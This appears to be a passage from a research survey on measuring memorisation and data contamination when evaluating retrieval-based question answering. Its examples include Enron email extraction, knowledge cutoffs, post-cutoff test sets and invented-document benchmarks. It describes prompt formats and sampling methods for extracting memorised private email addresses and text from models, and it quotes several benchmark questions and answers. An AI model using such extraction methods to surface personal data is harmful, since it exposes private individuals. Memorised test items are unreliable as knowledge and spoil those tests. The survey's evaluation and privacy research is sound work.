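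Greedy extraction can miss text that a model has nearly memorised. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a passage where the model Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens right. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy extraction took the wrong one and never returned to the passage. If tokens had been picked partly at random, as they are in normal use, Pythia would have produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

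Probabilistic extraction measures this chance directly. The probability q of producing the exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. More attempts raise the chance of at least one success, so if q is 16.2%, thirteen attempts give a chance of about 90%. A single pass through the model is enough to compute q, so nobody has to run all those attempts.

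Hayes and colleagues applied both methods to 10,000 examples from the Enron corpus. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, did much the same with another 10,000. The figures are the percentage of emails whose continuation the model could reproduce exactly:

| Pythia model | Greedy (Hayes and colleagues) | Maximum (Hayes and colleagues) | Greedy (Cooper and colleagues) | Chance of at least 1 in 1,000 (Cooper and colleagues) |
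|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.76% | | 0.74% | 1.92% |
| 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% | 1.81% | 3.53% |
| 6.9B | | | 2.86% | 5.16% |
| 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% | 3.84% | 6.52% |

The "maximum" is the share of emails that the model would reproduce given unlimited attempts. It includes continuations produced only once in many thousands of tries, so it is a poor guide to what a user would see. Cooper and colleagues' threshold of 1 in 1,000 is fairly strict, because to reach it over 50 tokens, a model has to give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

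When Cooper and colleagues also accepted continuations with up to five token edits, the figure for Pythia 12B rose to 7.80%. For OLMo 2 13B on Wikipedia articles from its own training data, it was 1.88%. Pythia therefore reproduced private email more readily than OLMo, a model of similar size, reproduced Wikipedia. Repetition may be the reason, because the Enron corpus contains many duplicates, as the EnronQA table shows, and the Pile kept them. Ryan and colleagues removed duplicates from their test, but that doesn't change what a model was trained on.

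### News articles inside private mail

A model might also produce a continuation it hasn't memorised, because the text is predictable. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 emails from a 2007 collection for testing spam filters, which they assumed the model had not seen in training. Pythia 2.8B reproduced fewer than 1% of them, even with hundreds of thousands of attempts per email.

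Cooper and colleagues found that many of the genuine messages in that collection were news digests containing whole articles copied word for word. These articles had probably also appeared on websites, and so in training data. The team removed the digests and kept 2,000 emails. None of the four Pythia models could reproduce any of these emails, even with five edits allowed. Copied news may therefore account for some of the few matches that Hayes and colleagues found, though the two teams used different limits.

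This matters well beyond spam filters, because people often forward articles, press releases and newsletters, as Enron's employees did. The near-duplicates that Ryan and colleagues removed included emails that look like press cuttings, with the subject "Enron Mentions" followed by a date. The emails they put back for ConcurrentQA include "Internet Daily for November 16, 2001" and "California Energy Crisis Timeline". The email that gives the figure of 2.6 million shares for CalPERS also reads like a news report.

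Leaving a private email collection out of the training data doesn't remove public copies of text that people pasted into their emails. A model could therefore answer a question about an Enron email even if its developer had left out the whole Enron corpus. Before writing questions, an evaluator can search the web for a distinctive sentence or two from each email. This will catch many copied articles, but it will miss pages that state the same fact in other words.

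### Reciting an email and answering a question about it

Llama 3.1 70B could answer hardly any EnronQA questions without being given the emails. For about 650 of the 10,000 emails that Cooper and colleagues tried, the largest Pythia model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of reciting the passage. These findings are compatible because they concern different tasks and models.

An extraction test gives the model 50 tokens of the original email, whereas a question gives it a few names and asks for a fact. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, compared the two on the same facts. They collected 3,238 people's names and email addresses from the Enron corpus and tested GPT-Neo, which was trained on that corpus. Given the 200 tokens that came before an address in the original email, the largest version (2.7 billion parameters) completed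 8.80% of the addresses correctly. Given "name:" and the person's name, followed by "email:", it got one of the 3,238 addresses right.

The best prompt that used only a name imitated the header that mail programs put above a quoted message, and it reached 1.24%. When Huang and colleagues used only the end of that header, from the person's name onwards, the model got none right. It seems to have stored the addresses mostly as parts of strings, and to have needed the right string to retrieve them. This is the difference between verbatim and factual memorisation that FictionalQA describes. However, GPT-Neo is small and old by current standards, and a larger model may be better at using its training data.

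Facts from the mail can get into a model's weights in a usable form. Ryan and colleagues trained small sets of additional weights for Llama 3.1 8B on reworded EnronQA questions and their answers, with ten passes through the data. They then asked the questions in the original wording. With 10,000 facts to learn, the best version answered 79% correctly, against 92% for a system that searched the list of questions and answers. But the training text was already written as questions and answers, and a model trained only on the emails has a much harder task.

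The second difference is that Pythia's training data is public and Llama 3.1's isn't. Cooper and colleagues note that Meta trained its models up to Llama 3 on Books3, a collection of pirated books that is also part of the Pile. It is unknown whether the training data also included the Enron mail, and the same is true of most commercial models.

The third problem is that the groundedness check removed questions that Llama 3.1 70B could answer without the email, and Ryan and colleagues then used the same model to measure the no-context score. As with RECON's filtered questions, this almost guaranteed a low score. If the model had memorised a tenth of the facts in the emails, the check would have removed most of the evidence.

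The score of under 5% still implies that, for that model and those questions, correct answers in the retrieval experiments must have depended on the emails in nearly every case. But it doesn't show that Llama had never seen the mail, or that another model would score as low. GPT-4o had no part in the filtering, so its no-context score would be more informative. An even better test would be to put the questions that failed the groundedness check to a model known to have trained on the Pile, and to a similar model that hadn't. The difference between their scores would estimate how much a model learns from the emails in a form it can use.

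### Addresses that anyone can guess

A model can also be right about a private email it has never seen. Enron's addresses follow the pattern firstname.lastname@enron.com, so a model that knows the pattern can give the address of almost any employee. Huang and colleagues excluded all enron.com addresses from their study for this reason.

Guessing was a problem even with the other addresses. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-Neo which domain a person's address belonged to and gave it five examples from that domain, its accuracy rose to 37.06%. But a simple program that builds addresses from names by rule got 46.85%, so the model's score alone doesn't show a serious leak. Nearly all of the model's correct answers also followed standard patterns.

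Other company habits are just as easy to guess, such as always holding a weekly meeting on Monday or always making invoices due in 30 days. One way to detect guessing is to ask the same question about an employee who doesn't exist. If the model confidently gives an address in the usual form, its correct answers about real employees are poor evidence that it either remembered the addresses or read them in a retrieved passage, so a retrieval test should leave such questions out.

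### Other sources of email

Because Enron's mail is so widely available, an evaluator may prefer mail that has never been public. A company can use its own. Recent internal email is less likely to be in a model's training data, and it resembles what the system will have to search. But nobody outside the company can check the questions, correct the answer key or repeat the test with another model. Readers can't verify the no-context and gold-passage scores, even if the company publishes them and explains how it wrote the questions. Running the test on a hosted model also discloses the mail to the model's provider.

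Licensing an archive from another company would let several research groups work on the same mail. They still could not publish it, and the seller might license the same archive to a model developer. A contract could forbid this only for licenses granted after it is signed.

Consent is difficult in either case. The owner of a mailbox can agree to its use, but most of the messages in it involve other people, who may never hear about the test. Ryan and colleagues used the 2015 version of the Enron corpus to respect earlier removal requests, and they promise to act on new ones. This is fair to the people concerned, but it means the test can change, and scores from before and after a removal may not be comparable. Keeping the old version available would allow comparison but defeat the purpose of the removal. Deleting an email from EnronQA also does not delete it from existing copies of the Pile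 or from the weights of models trained on them.

An invented mailbox avoids most of these difficulties. In *EmailBench*, Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) created one with 65 messages, a calendar, contacts and a task list. They took themes and working relationships from the Enron corpus but copied no emails, and plan to release the whole set.

Unlike EnronQA, EmailBench tests whether a model can carry out tasks in a mailbox, such as sorting messages into folders or arranging a meeting. The best of eight model configurations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 33.5% of the 206 tasks, although 99.7% of its individual commands ran without an error. A mailbox of 65 messages is also much easier to search than the inboxes in EnronQA.

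The mailbox's contents are also partly familiar. It belongs to "Vince Kaminski", the name of a real Enron executive, and one task involves folders called Raptor, Dynegy and FERC. Raptor was a group of Enron's financial vehicles, Dynegy was a rival that nearly bought Enron, and FERC is the regulator that released Enron's emails. A model that has read about Enron's collapse could guess how some of the messages fit together. Singh and colleagues' approach would be a better test of reading with an invented company as well as invented messages.

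## Does text published after the knowledge cutoff stay unseen?

If email that has never been public is too hard to get, an evaluator can use text written after the model's training ended. To find it, the evaluator keeps only documents dated after the model's knowledge cutoff. New text appears every day, and anyone can read it and check the questions, which isn't true of a company's private email.

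An evaluator testing several models can set one date for all of them or a separate date for each. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) uses one date. It tests whether AI agents (models that can run programs and searches) can reproduce the findings of biomedical papers. The latest cutoff among its eight models was June 2026, so it includes only papers that first appeared between July and September 2026. Every model gets the same questions, but a single model with a recent cutoff can rule out a lot of text that could have been used to test the others.

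In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) ask models to forecast events whose outcomes are already known, and leave out a model's answer if the question opened before that model's own cutoff. GPT-5.4, with a cutoff of August 2025, got 69.2% of all 120 questions right without any tools, and 52.7% of those that opened after its cutoff. The published figures imply that 55 questions remained after filtering, and that GPT-5.4 got about 83% of the other 65 right. 118 questions remained for GPT-4o, which has a cutoff of October 2023, so the two models' filtered scores come from different sets of questions.

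Publication dates need checking, especially if the system can search a live database during the test. Li and colleagues found that some databases give 1 January when the real date is missing, so a search limited to papers from before June could return one from August. Filtering search results may not remove all later information either. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, put several filters between a forecasting system and the web, but a second model still flagged later information in 1.5% of the results that got through.

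### One date for thousands of sources

A knowledge cutoff is a single date for a huge mixture of sources, and a model may know some of them only as they stood years earlier. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, call the date that fits a particular source the model's effective cutoff. They estimate it from perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens,

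perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Text that resembles the training data usually has a lower perplexity.

Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and collected a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every version, dropped the most extreme values and averaged the rest by month. They treat the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

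The Wikipedia versions that best fitted Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were from around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile, the corpus used to train all three. The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the versions that fitted it best were from 2019. FalconRW's developers left wikipedia.org out of its training data, but the model still had an effective cutoff of around January 2020 because other websites carry copies of Wikipedia articles.

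Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. New web crawls pick up many old pages along with new ones. Programs that remove duplicates also miss copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can outweigh one recent version.

An effective cutoff earlier than the stated one does not harm a test on unseen text, because documents from after the stated date are still new to the model. Starting the test period earlier for that reason would be a mistake, though. RedPajama fitted the 2019 articles best, but it had also trained on the 2023 ones and could have learned facts from the years between. The lowest point of the curve shows which version a model fits best, and the model may have trained on later versions too.

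### Several cutoffs in one model

Like most kinds of membership inference, perplexity tests don't work on many commercial services. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) uses plain questions instead. It asks each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 2. A program then looks for dates at which the average score changes abruptly. It divides the timeline into periods within which the scores are as uniform as possible, with a penalty for each extra break to prevent too many splits.

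| Model | Stated cutoff | Breaks found | Average score in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two breaks may have been trained mainly on data up to the first break, then on a smaller amount of newer text. The developers haven't published enough to check this conjecture.

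The dates in the results give a reason for doubt. Kimi K2, two versions of Mistral Medium and Gemma 3 27B all have their first break on 26 February 2023, and Claude Sonnet 4 has its first a week earlier. The four developers of these models are unlikely to have changed their training data in the same week. They may all have used the same collection of web pages, or the questions may have become harder from that week on.

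Refusals also complicate the results. The prompt told models not to speculate and to admit when they didn't know. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 28.7% of the questions in the first period, 46.8% in the second and 95.1% in the third. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about recent events, so a score near zero may partly reflect that training rather than a lack of knowledge. GPT-OSS-120B refused much less often and earned about a tenth of the possible marks after its break. Some of the answers that earned marks may be guesses, but they could also be facts from the ten months between the break and the stated cutoff.

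Asking the model for its cutoff is no better. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year before both its stated and measured cutoffs. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

The greater danger for a test is training that continues after the stated cutoff. Developers usually follow the main training with further stages that teach the model to follow instructions or reward it for good answers, and these stages can use newer text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither a stated cutoff nor a publication date can rule out exposure during these stages. For a model whose weights anyone can download, Pęzik and colleagues point out that the release date is a firm limit, because text published later can't affect weights that have already been released. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the release date is a firm limit only if the developer keeps a fixed version available. An evaluator who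 wants to be strict should therefore use text published after the release date of a fixed version, not merely after the stated cutoff.

### Old facts in new documents

A document published after the cutoff can contain facts that were published before it. Biomedical researchers often post a preprint, a version of a paper that hasn't yet been through a journal's review, months before the journal publishes it. Li and colleagues therefore dated each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print. This removed 95 candidates that had earlier preprints but would have looked new if dated only by journal publication.

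Even a study with no preprint can overlap with older work. The papers in BioStudyBench analyse existing public data, including a long-running US health survey, and other researchers may have reported similar results from the same data years earlier.

News articles also contain older facts, because reporters explain the background to their stories. When Pęzik and colleagues had a model write questions from news reports, one article from April 2022 produced a question about which horse had won the previous year's Grand National. Another question asked for the date of Cinco de Mayo, which is always 5 May. The researchers checked about 8,400 generated questions by hand and kept only a fifth.

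Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, relied on automatic checks. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 200 multiple-choice questions from articles dated 17 or 18 November 2025, dates they believed fell after the cutoffs of the five models they tested. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option for models that lacked the information. Without web search, the models chose the fifth option for 43% to 77% of the questions. When they chose one of the four answers, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

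Without context, the models answered between 19% and 39% of all questions correctly. GPT-5 mini, for example, answered 101 questions and got about 73 right, far more than the roughly 25 expected from guessing.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan acknowledge that earlier reports may have foreshadowed some of the events. One question came from a report on when the second season of the television series *Landman* would start, and broadcasters announce such dates well in advance. Other questions contained clues to their answers. One asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The unit suggests gold because Indian dealers usually quote gold by the 10 grams and silver by the kilogram. It's impossible to tell from the scores how much each weakness contributed, and some correct answers may have come from eliminating implausible options.

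Evaluators can write such questions better by starting from the fact rather than the article. They work out when anyone could first have known the fact, then search for older pages that state it or make it likely. A final football score passes this check, but the date of the match doesn't, because the league publishes its fixtures months ahead.

### New facts that a model can guess

Some facts are new but still easy to predict. Before choosing their final tasks, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol the research questions from 2,131 papers published after its cutoff, without the papers or any data. The model's responses described 85% of the findings as unknown to it, but it correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance of the effect in 83% of the papers that had found one.

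The model could have predicted these findings without having seen the papers. Researchers tend to study links they have some reason to expect, and a model that knows a lot of medicine can usually tell whether a risk factor will raise or lower the chance of a disease. Someone who always predicted an effect and tossed a coin for its direction would get about half of these findings right.

Li and colleagues gave low priority to the findings that GPT-6 Sol had predicted, and further checks cut the set to 25 tasks. An answer passes if its main estimate falls within the paper's 95% confidence interval. If the paper reports only an association, the answer has to match its direction and significance. Each model tried every task three times without data and three times with data and tools:

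| Model | Stated cutoff | Passed without data | Passed with data and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 46.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | May 2026 | 24.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 50.7% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 40.0% | 94.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | January 2026 | 26.7% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | December 2025 | 25.3% | 76.0% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | November 2025 | 26.7% | 66.7% |
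| Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 | 24.0% | 56.0% |

Even on screened tasks from after every model's cutoff, the models passed between a quarter and half without any data. The differences in pass rate don't follow the cutoffs. GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8 had the same pass rate, although Luna's training data ran eight months later. GPT-6 Astra passed twice as many tasks as Luna despite its slightly earlier cutoff. The differences seem to reflect how well the models predict results more than how many of the papers they have seen, though 25 tasks are too few to be sure.

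Specific details are harder to guess than general findings. A model may predict that a drug lowers blood pressure, but it is unlikely to guess how many patients dropped out of the trial. An evaluator testing whether a model reads its retrieved passages can ask for such details, provided that a real user would want them.

### Obscure events from the last 90 days

Prominent events are also a problem because many websites repeat them within hours, and a developer's later training stages may pick them up quickly. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test designed to exclude both predictable and prominent facts. It has 335 questions for agents that search the web. Each question depends on something published in the 90 days before the test was built.

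The developers began with six databases of new, dated events, covering world news, films and television, video games, software security flaws, sports matches and earthquakes. They dropped any event whose main facts could be worked out from older information, and any with a large audience or heavy press coverage, using a separate threshold for each database. They also removed facts that might still change, such as a film's total box-office takings, because the answer key would soon be wrong.

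People then wrote the questions. Each writer first had to solve at least two of ten questions from BrowseComp, an older public test of difficult web searches. Each question needed a single short answer that didn't appear in the first three pages of search results for that question. At least one of its clues had to come from the last 90 days.

A separate team checked every question for other answers that would fit the clues. Three people also tried to solve each question by searching, and if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes, the developers dropped the question as too easy. For each recent page the writer had used, the team searched for an older page with the same evidence. If they found one for every recent page, they discarded the question because it didn't depend on new information.

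This last check is stricter than comparing publication dates, but the answer itself can still be old. One question describes a software flaw disclosed in 2026, then asks for the year of an older flaw in an email marketing tool. The answer is 2020. The question also mentions that attackers could use two PHP files with very similar names, so a model that remembered the older flaw might find the year without identifying the 2026 one.

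Without tools, every model scored below 2%, or about six questions. On a version of BrowseComp, models tested the same way scored roughly 20% to 44%. The developers had already found signs that agents on BrowseComp often search only to confirm a guess.

With web search, scores on the new test ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that scores were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and its table supports this for nine of the eleven models. The exceptions were DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fell by 23.1 points, and DeepSeek v3.2, which fell by only 13.8. Seed 2.0 had the largest drop, at 35.8 points.

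The new questions could simply be harder, so the developers asked another group of people to solve questions from both sets by searching. Everyone had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took similar amounts of time.

This makes greater difficulty a less likely explanation, but people and agents don't find the same things hard. An agent's search service may not include a recent page on an obscure subject, or its tool may fail to load the page, while a person with an ordinary browser has no trouble. Some of the fall could therefore come from the search tools rather than from the model being unable to answer from memory.

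The models also ranked fairly similarly on BrowseComp and the new test. Across all eleven models, the rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 means the same order. However, GLM 5.1, which led the open models on BrowseComp with 68.0%, fell to 33.9% on the new test, behind DeepSeek v3.2, which had been last. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and a Chinese-language test of the same kind was higher, at 0.87, but with so few models, the difference could be partly chance.

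Using only obscure events leaves out the main news of the day, which many people ask search systems about. Filtering out questions that models can already answer has the same drawback.

### Weaker memory or harder questions?

Evaluators sometimes use the cutoff date to check whether a model has memorised a test. They compare its scores on questions published before and after the cutoff, and take a lower score on the later questions as a sign that the model had seen the earlier ones. But the two sets may differ in difficulty. Harder later questions will lower the score even if the model has memorised nothing, and easier ones may hide the effect of memorisation by keeping the score steady.

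Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that the way the questions are written matters too. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and used the model o4-mini to write questions that take several steps of reasoning. After checks, 1,643 questions remained, which they put to eight models with different cutoffs. Scores rose after the cutoff by an average of 2.19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78).

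They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers, with five blanks each, and tested three of the models. This time the scores, given by a judge model, fell after the cutoff by 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points. With about 2,000 blanks split roughly evenly between the two periods, even a difference of four points could arise by chance. A similar test on abstracts from an earlier collection gave clearer falls of 3.5 to 5.3 points.

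The strongest evidence comes from rewriting existing questions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored clearly lower on problems released after their cutoffs in LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems with known release dates. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini reword 400 of the set's problems so that the same programs would still solve them, and the clear drop disappeared. When they reworded multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0, and GPT-4's 1.0-point drop became a 2.8-point rise.

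Zhang and colleagues think that rewriting stops a model from recognising the original text. To test this, they took 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo 2 and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first among 10,000 sampled documents 77.5% of the time, compared with 17.5% for questions that o4-mini had written. OLMo 2 had trained on all 40 papers, so a steady score across the cutoff doesn't show that a model hasn't trained on the source. Zhang and colleagues make the same point, and add that the later papers may have produced easier questions.

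In Murphy's forecasting experiments, differences in difficulty between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. Murphy deals with this by comparing systems on the same questions. This doesn't work directly across a cutoff, because the earlier and later questions can't be the same, but an evaluator can run a second system on both sets to see which is harder.

In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for a literature search test. They asked researchers which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped, with a finished project. A system receives the project's starting question and has to find those papers among about 191,000. A model trained on the finished paper might remember its reference list, which contains most of the right answers.

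One study compared 23 projects published between February and December 2025 with 23 published between May and August 2026. The earlier projects were harder for every system. For a fixed search program, which ranks papers by how close their meaning is to the question, the top 100 results included 49% of the right papers for the earlier projects and 63% for the later ones. Because the two sets differed in difficulty, the models' higher raw scores on the later projects don't by themselves show that models do better on papers they couldn't have seen.

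Kim and colleagues therefore measured how far each model beat the search program within each period. The calculation is

(model − search program, before the cutoff) − (model − search program, after the cutoff).

If difficulty affects GPT-5.6 Sol and the search program equally, comparing them cancels it out and leaves the benefit of having seen the earlier papers. The model's cutoff falls between the two periods. Its share of right papers in the top 20 was higher than the search program's by 0.07 before the cutoff and by 0.06 after it, a difference of only 0.01.

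That is no sign of memory, but 23 projects in each period are too few to detect a modest benefit. The method also works only if the search program had no advantage on the earlier papers, and it may have had one because it is a neural network that also learned from text. A keyword method such as BM25 would avoid this problem, but harder questions might affect it differently from the model.

Memory is a likely reason for much of GPT-5.4's advantage on the older forecasting questions, where it got 83% right. Those questions may also have been easier, but GPT-4o, which has a much earlier cutoff, got 53.4% right on nearly the whole set. To match GPT-5.4 on the older questions, GPT-4o would have had to get about four out of five of the newer ones wrong, so the older questions were probably not that easy.

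### Telling a model to forget

New text is often scarce. An alternative is to use older text and tell the model to ignore what it learned later, typically by asking it to act as an AI whose knowledge ends on a set date, such as 31 December 2020. Asai, Lin and colleagues tested how well this works with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026).

On direct questions about events, the models answered as if they had no information about the later facts 65% to 81% of the time. They did worse when a later event affected the answer without being mentioned. For example, a model told to ignore everything after 2019 might be asked when Tokyo will hold its next Olympics. The right answer is 2020, but a model trained on text about the pandemic may answer 2021. On a strict measure, which accepts only the answer that would have been right at the time, the plain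 instruction worked for 39% of such questions with Llama, 51% with GPT-4o and 62% with gpt-oss-120b.

Asai and colleagues tried adding two instructions to the prompt. One tells the model to first restate its pretended cutoff, and the other tells it to first recall relevant facts from before that date, with their years. The best combination for each model raised success rates to between 59% and 71%. Asking the model to reason step by step often lowered the success rate, in GPT-4o's case from 51% to 25%. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning brings up more of the facts that the model is supposed to ignore.

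Another, simpler test used 900 historical events, going back to the thirteenth century. Llama had to answer as if the year were up to nine years before an event, and say whether the event had ever happened. It answered correctly 72% of the time with the plain instruction and almost 90% with the best prompt. Llama could date all of these events correctly, so its failures came from not suppressing information it had learned.

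Li and colleagues rejected this approach for BioStudyBench because earlier studies had found similar failures. Even if models always obeyed the instruction, the approach would be a poor basis for a retrieval test. The facts would still be in the weights, so a model could score zero without the passage, then use its memory to pick out the right sentence when given the passage.

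## Does text written for the test work better?

Telling a model to ignore a fact it has learned is unreliable, so some evaluators invent facts that no model can have learned. They don't have to check whether these facts were already published. They also control what each document contains, so they can remove a single fact and see whether the answer changes. The main drawbacks are that invented text may contain mistakes or not resemble the documents people use, and that a model can still guess some of the answers.

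### Eighteen thousand invented documents

Monteiro and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow hired a data firm to produce RepLiQA, a set of 17,954 invented documents with 89,770 questions. ServiceNow released it in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025.

The firm's 80 to 90 writers, all in India, wrote documents of about 1,000 words on 17 topics, including company policies, local politics and regional folklore. They took names from random name generators and searched the web to make sure none belonged to real people or organisations. A program then shortened each document, and other workers wrote five questions from the short version. Another group answered the questions from the full document and marked the paragraph they had used.

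The question writers never saw the full document, and about a fifth of their questions have no answer in it. Monteiro and colleagues wanted some unanswerable questions to test abstention.

The RepLiQA paper tested 18 models on the first part of its dataset, and 16 of these on TriviaQA questions with Wikipedia pages. Its main measure was word recall, the share of the answer key's words that appear in the reply, which is unrelated to retriever recall. All 16 models scored lower on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA. Claude 3 Sonnet fell least, from 75.4% to 66.5%, and Command R+ fell most, from 86.5% to 46.4%.

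Six of the models also answered without documents. These are their word recall scores:

| Model | TriviaQA, no document | TriviaQA, with document | RepLiQA, no document | RepLiQA, with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 82.9% | 81.0% | 34.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 86.8% | 8.6% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.4% | 87.0% | 16.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0% | 71.0% | 19.4% | 54.8% |
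| Mistral Large | 88.1% | 86.8% | 26.5% | 72.3% |
| Mistral Small | 80.9% | 84.3% | 23.2% | 64.4% |

On TriviaQA, only Llama 3 8B gained more than four points from the Wikipedia page, and GPT-4o lost six. Monteiro and colleagues suspect that the pages contained distracting information. The prompts may also have contributed, because the model was instructed to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the page lacked the answer, but was described as an "all knowing genius" when it had no page.

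On RepLiQA, every model did far better with the document than without it. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. They do show that people can write text that those models could rarely answer questions about from memory.

### How much of the gap is memory?

Monteiro and colleagues conclude from the gap in scores between TriviaQA and RepLiQA that models tend to rely more on memory than on the documents they are given. That doesn't follow, because the sets differ in more than how familiar their content is to the models. TriviaQA's answers are mostly names, while RepLiQA's are often whole sentences, so a correct reply to a RepLiQA question can lose marks for being worded differently. ServiceNow itself calls the explanation for the gap "somewhat nuanced" on its website.

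The results depend heavily on the measure. F1 also falls when a reply contains unnecessary words, and four of the 16 models scored higher on F1 for RepLiQA than for TriviaQA. Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 33.2% on TriviaQA to 55.4% on RepLiQA, probably because its long replies lowered its score more when the right answer was only a word or two. Mistral Large had the highest word recall of all 18 models on RepLiQA but came eleventh on F1.

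The gap between the two sets can also change when the documents stay the same. In the published table, the gap was 16 points for the ordinary version of Llama 3 8B and 6 points for a version with extra training in question answering, though the accompanying text describes the changes the other way round. The extra training may have altered how the model phrases its answers as well as how it uses a document.

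Partial credit for guesses is another problem. One RepLiQA document describes a ransomware attack on the invented Greenfield University. The question asks which incident on 15 October 2023 emphasised the role of insiders in security breaches at educational institutions, and the answer key is "The ransomware attack on Greenfield University." A model without the document could easily guess "a ransomware attack on a university". If the scoring program ignores "a" and "the", as such programs usually do, the guess contains four of the five words in the key. It would score zero on exact match but 80% on word recall and 89% on F1, even though it lacks the university's name, the one detail that only the document could supply.

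Without documents, GPT-3.5 gave several lucky answers of this kind. When asked what a pogo-stick champion did at a warm-up event, it described a feat of pogo-stick jumping. When asked what an invented Dr Moreno had noted about lack of sleep, it mentioned depression and anxiety, which any doctor might mention. Its answer that a banshee is an omen of death was correct because the document used real folklore. Its word recall of 34.7% therefore greatly overstates how many questions it could answer, and its exact-match score was only 0.02%.

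*Citation Failure* (2025) reuses RepLiQA but keeps only questions whose answer and supporting paragraph both appear word for word in the document. This reduces the problem of wording and makes marking more reliable, but it favours questions that a model can answer by copying.

A model may also be able to spot some of RepLiQA's unanswerable questions from features such as their length. For *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a passage answers a question. With Qwen2.5 7B, the classifier ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 99.6% of the time on RepLiQA, against 94.7% on SQuAD 2.0, an older set based on Wikipedia. They warn that shortcuts in RepLiQA's text limit what such results show about understanding.

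### Did people write all of it?

The data firm told Monteiro and colleagues that its writers had used no language model. But 25 documents end with a bracketed note, such as "[Conclusion omitted as per user request]", and about 130 contain unfilled blanks, such as "[Your Company]". Chatbots often leave notes and blanks like these. The firm had not mentioned any instruction to leave out conclusions.

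Fewer than 1% of the documents have these marks, but a writer who used a chatbot and tidied up the text would leave none. Monteiro and colleagues ran the whole set through a program that detects machine-written text and found the results inconclusive.

Machine-written text would weaken the test because the chatbot's provider would have handled some of the documents before the test began, and because a language model may predict text from another language model more easily. More recent test sets use language models openly, and one provides some evidence of the second effect.

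### A fictional news archive

Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NEOQA*, had GPT-4o write news events, articles, questions and answers. Their set, NeoQA, has 15 invented stories, each consisting of ten events in order. GPT-4o builds up a story as follows:

1. It expands a one-sentence summary of an event into an outline of 20 to 30 separate facts, then checks and corrects the outline.
2. It adds the people, places and organisations to a list, which it updates after every event. The developers compare the names with Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones.
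3. It writes several incompatible summaries of what could happen next. A program picks one at random, and the process starts again.

The random choice makes GPT-4o less likely to retell a real event with the names changed. GPT-4o then writes articles about each event in four styles, including an objective one and a sensational one. Each article covers only some of the facts, and the developers know which ones, so they can withhold a fact by leaving out the articles that contain it.

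In one story, a blogger, Selvia Renek, publishes an investigation into a company, and it spreads under the hashtag #SourcingScandal. She later writes an article questioning whether a certification programme is robust enough. The model is asked what the author of the #SourcingScandal piece questioned about the programme. It needs one article to identify Renek and another to find out what she wrote.

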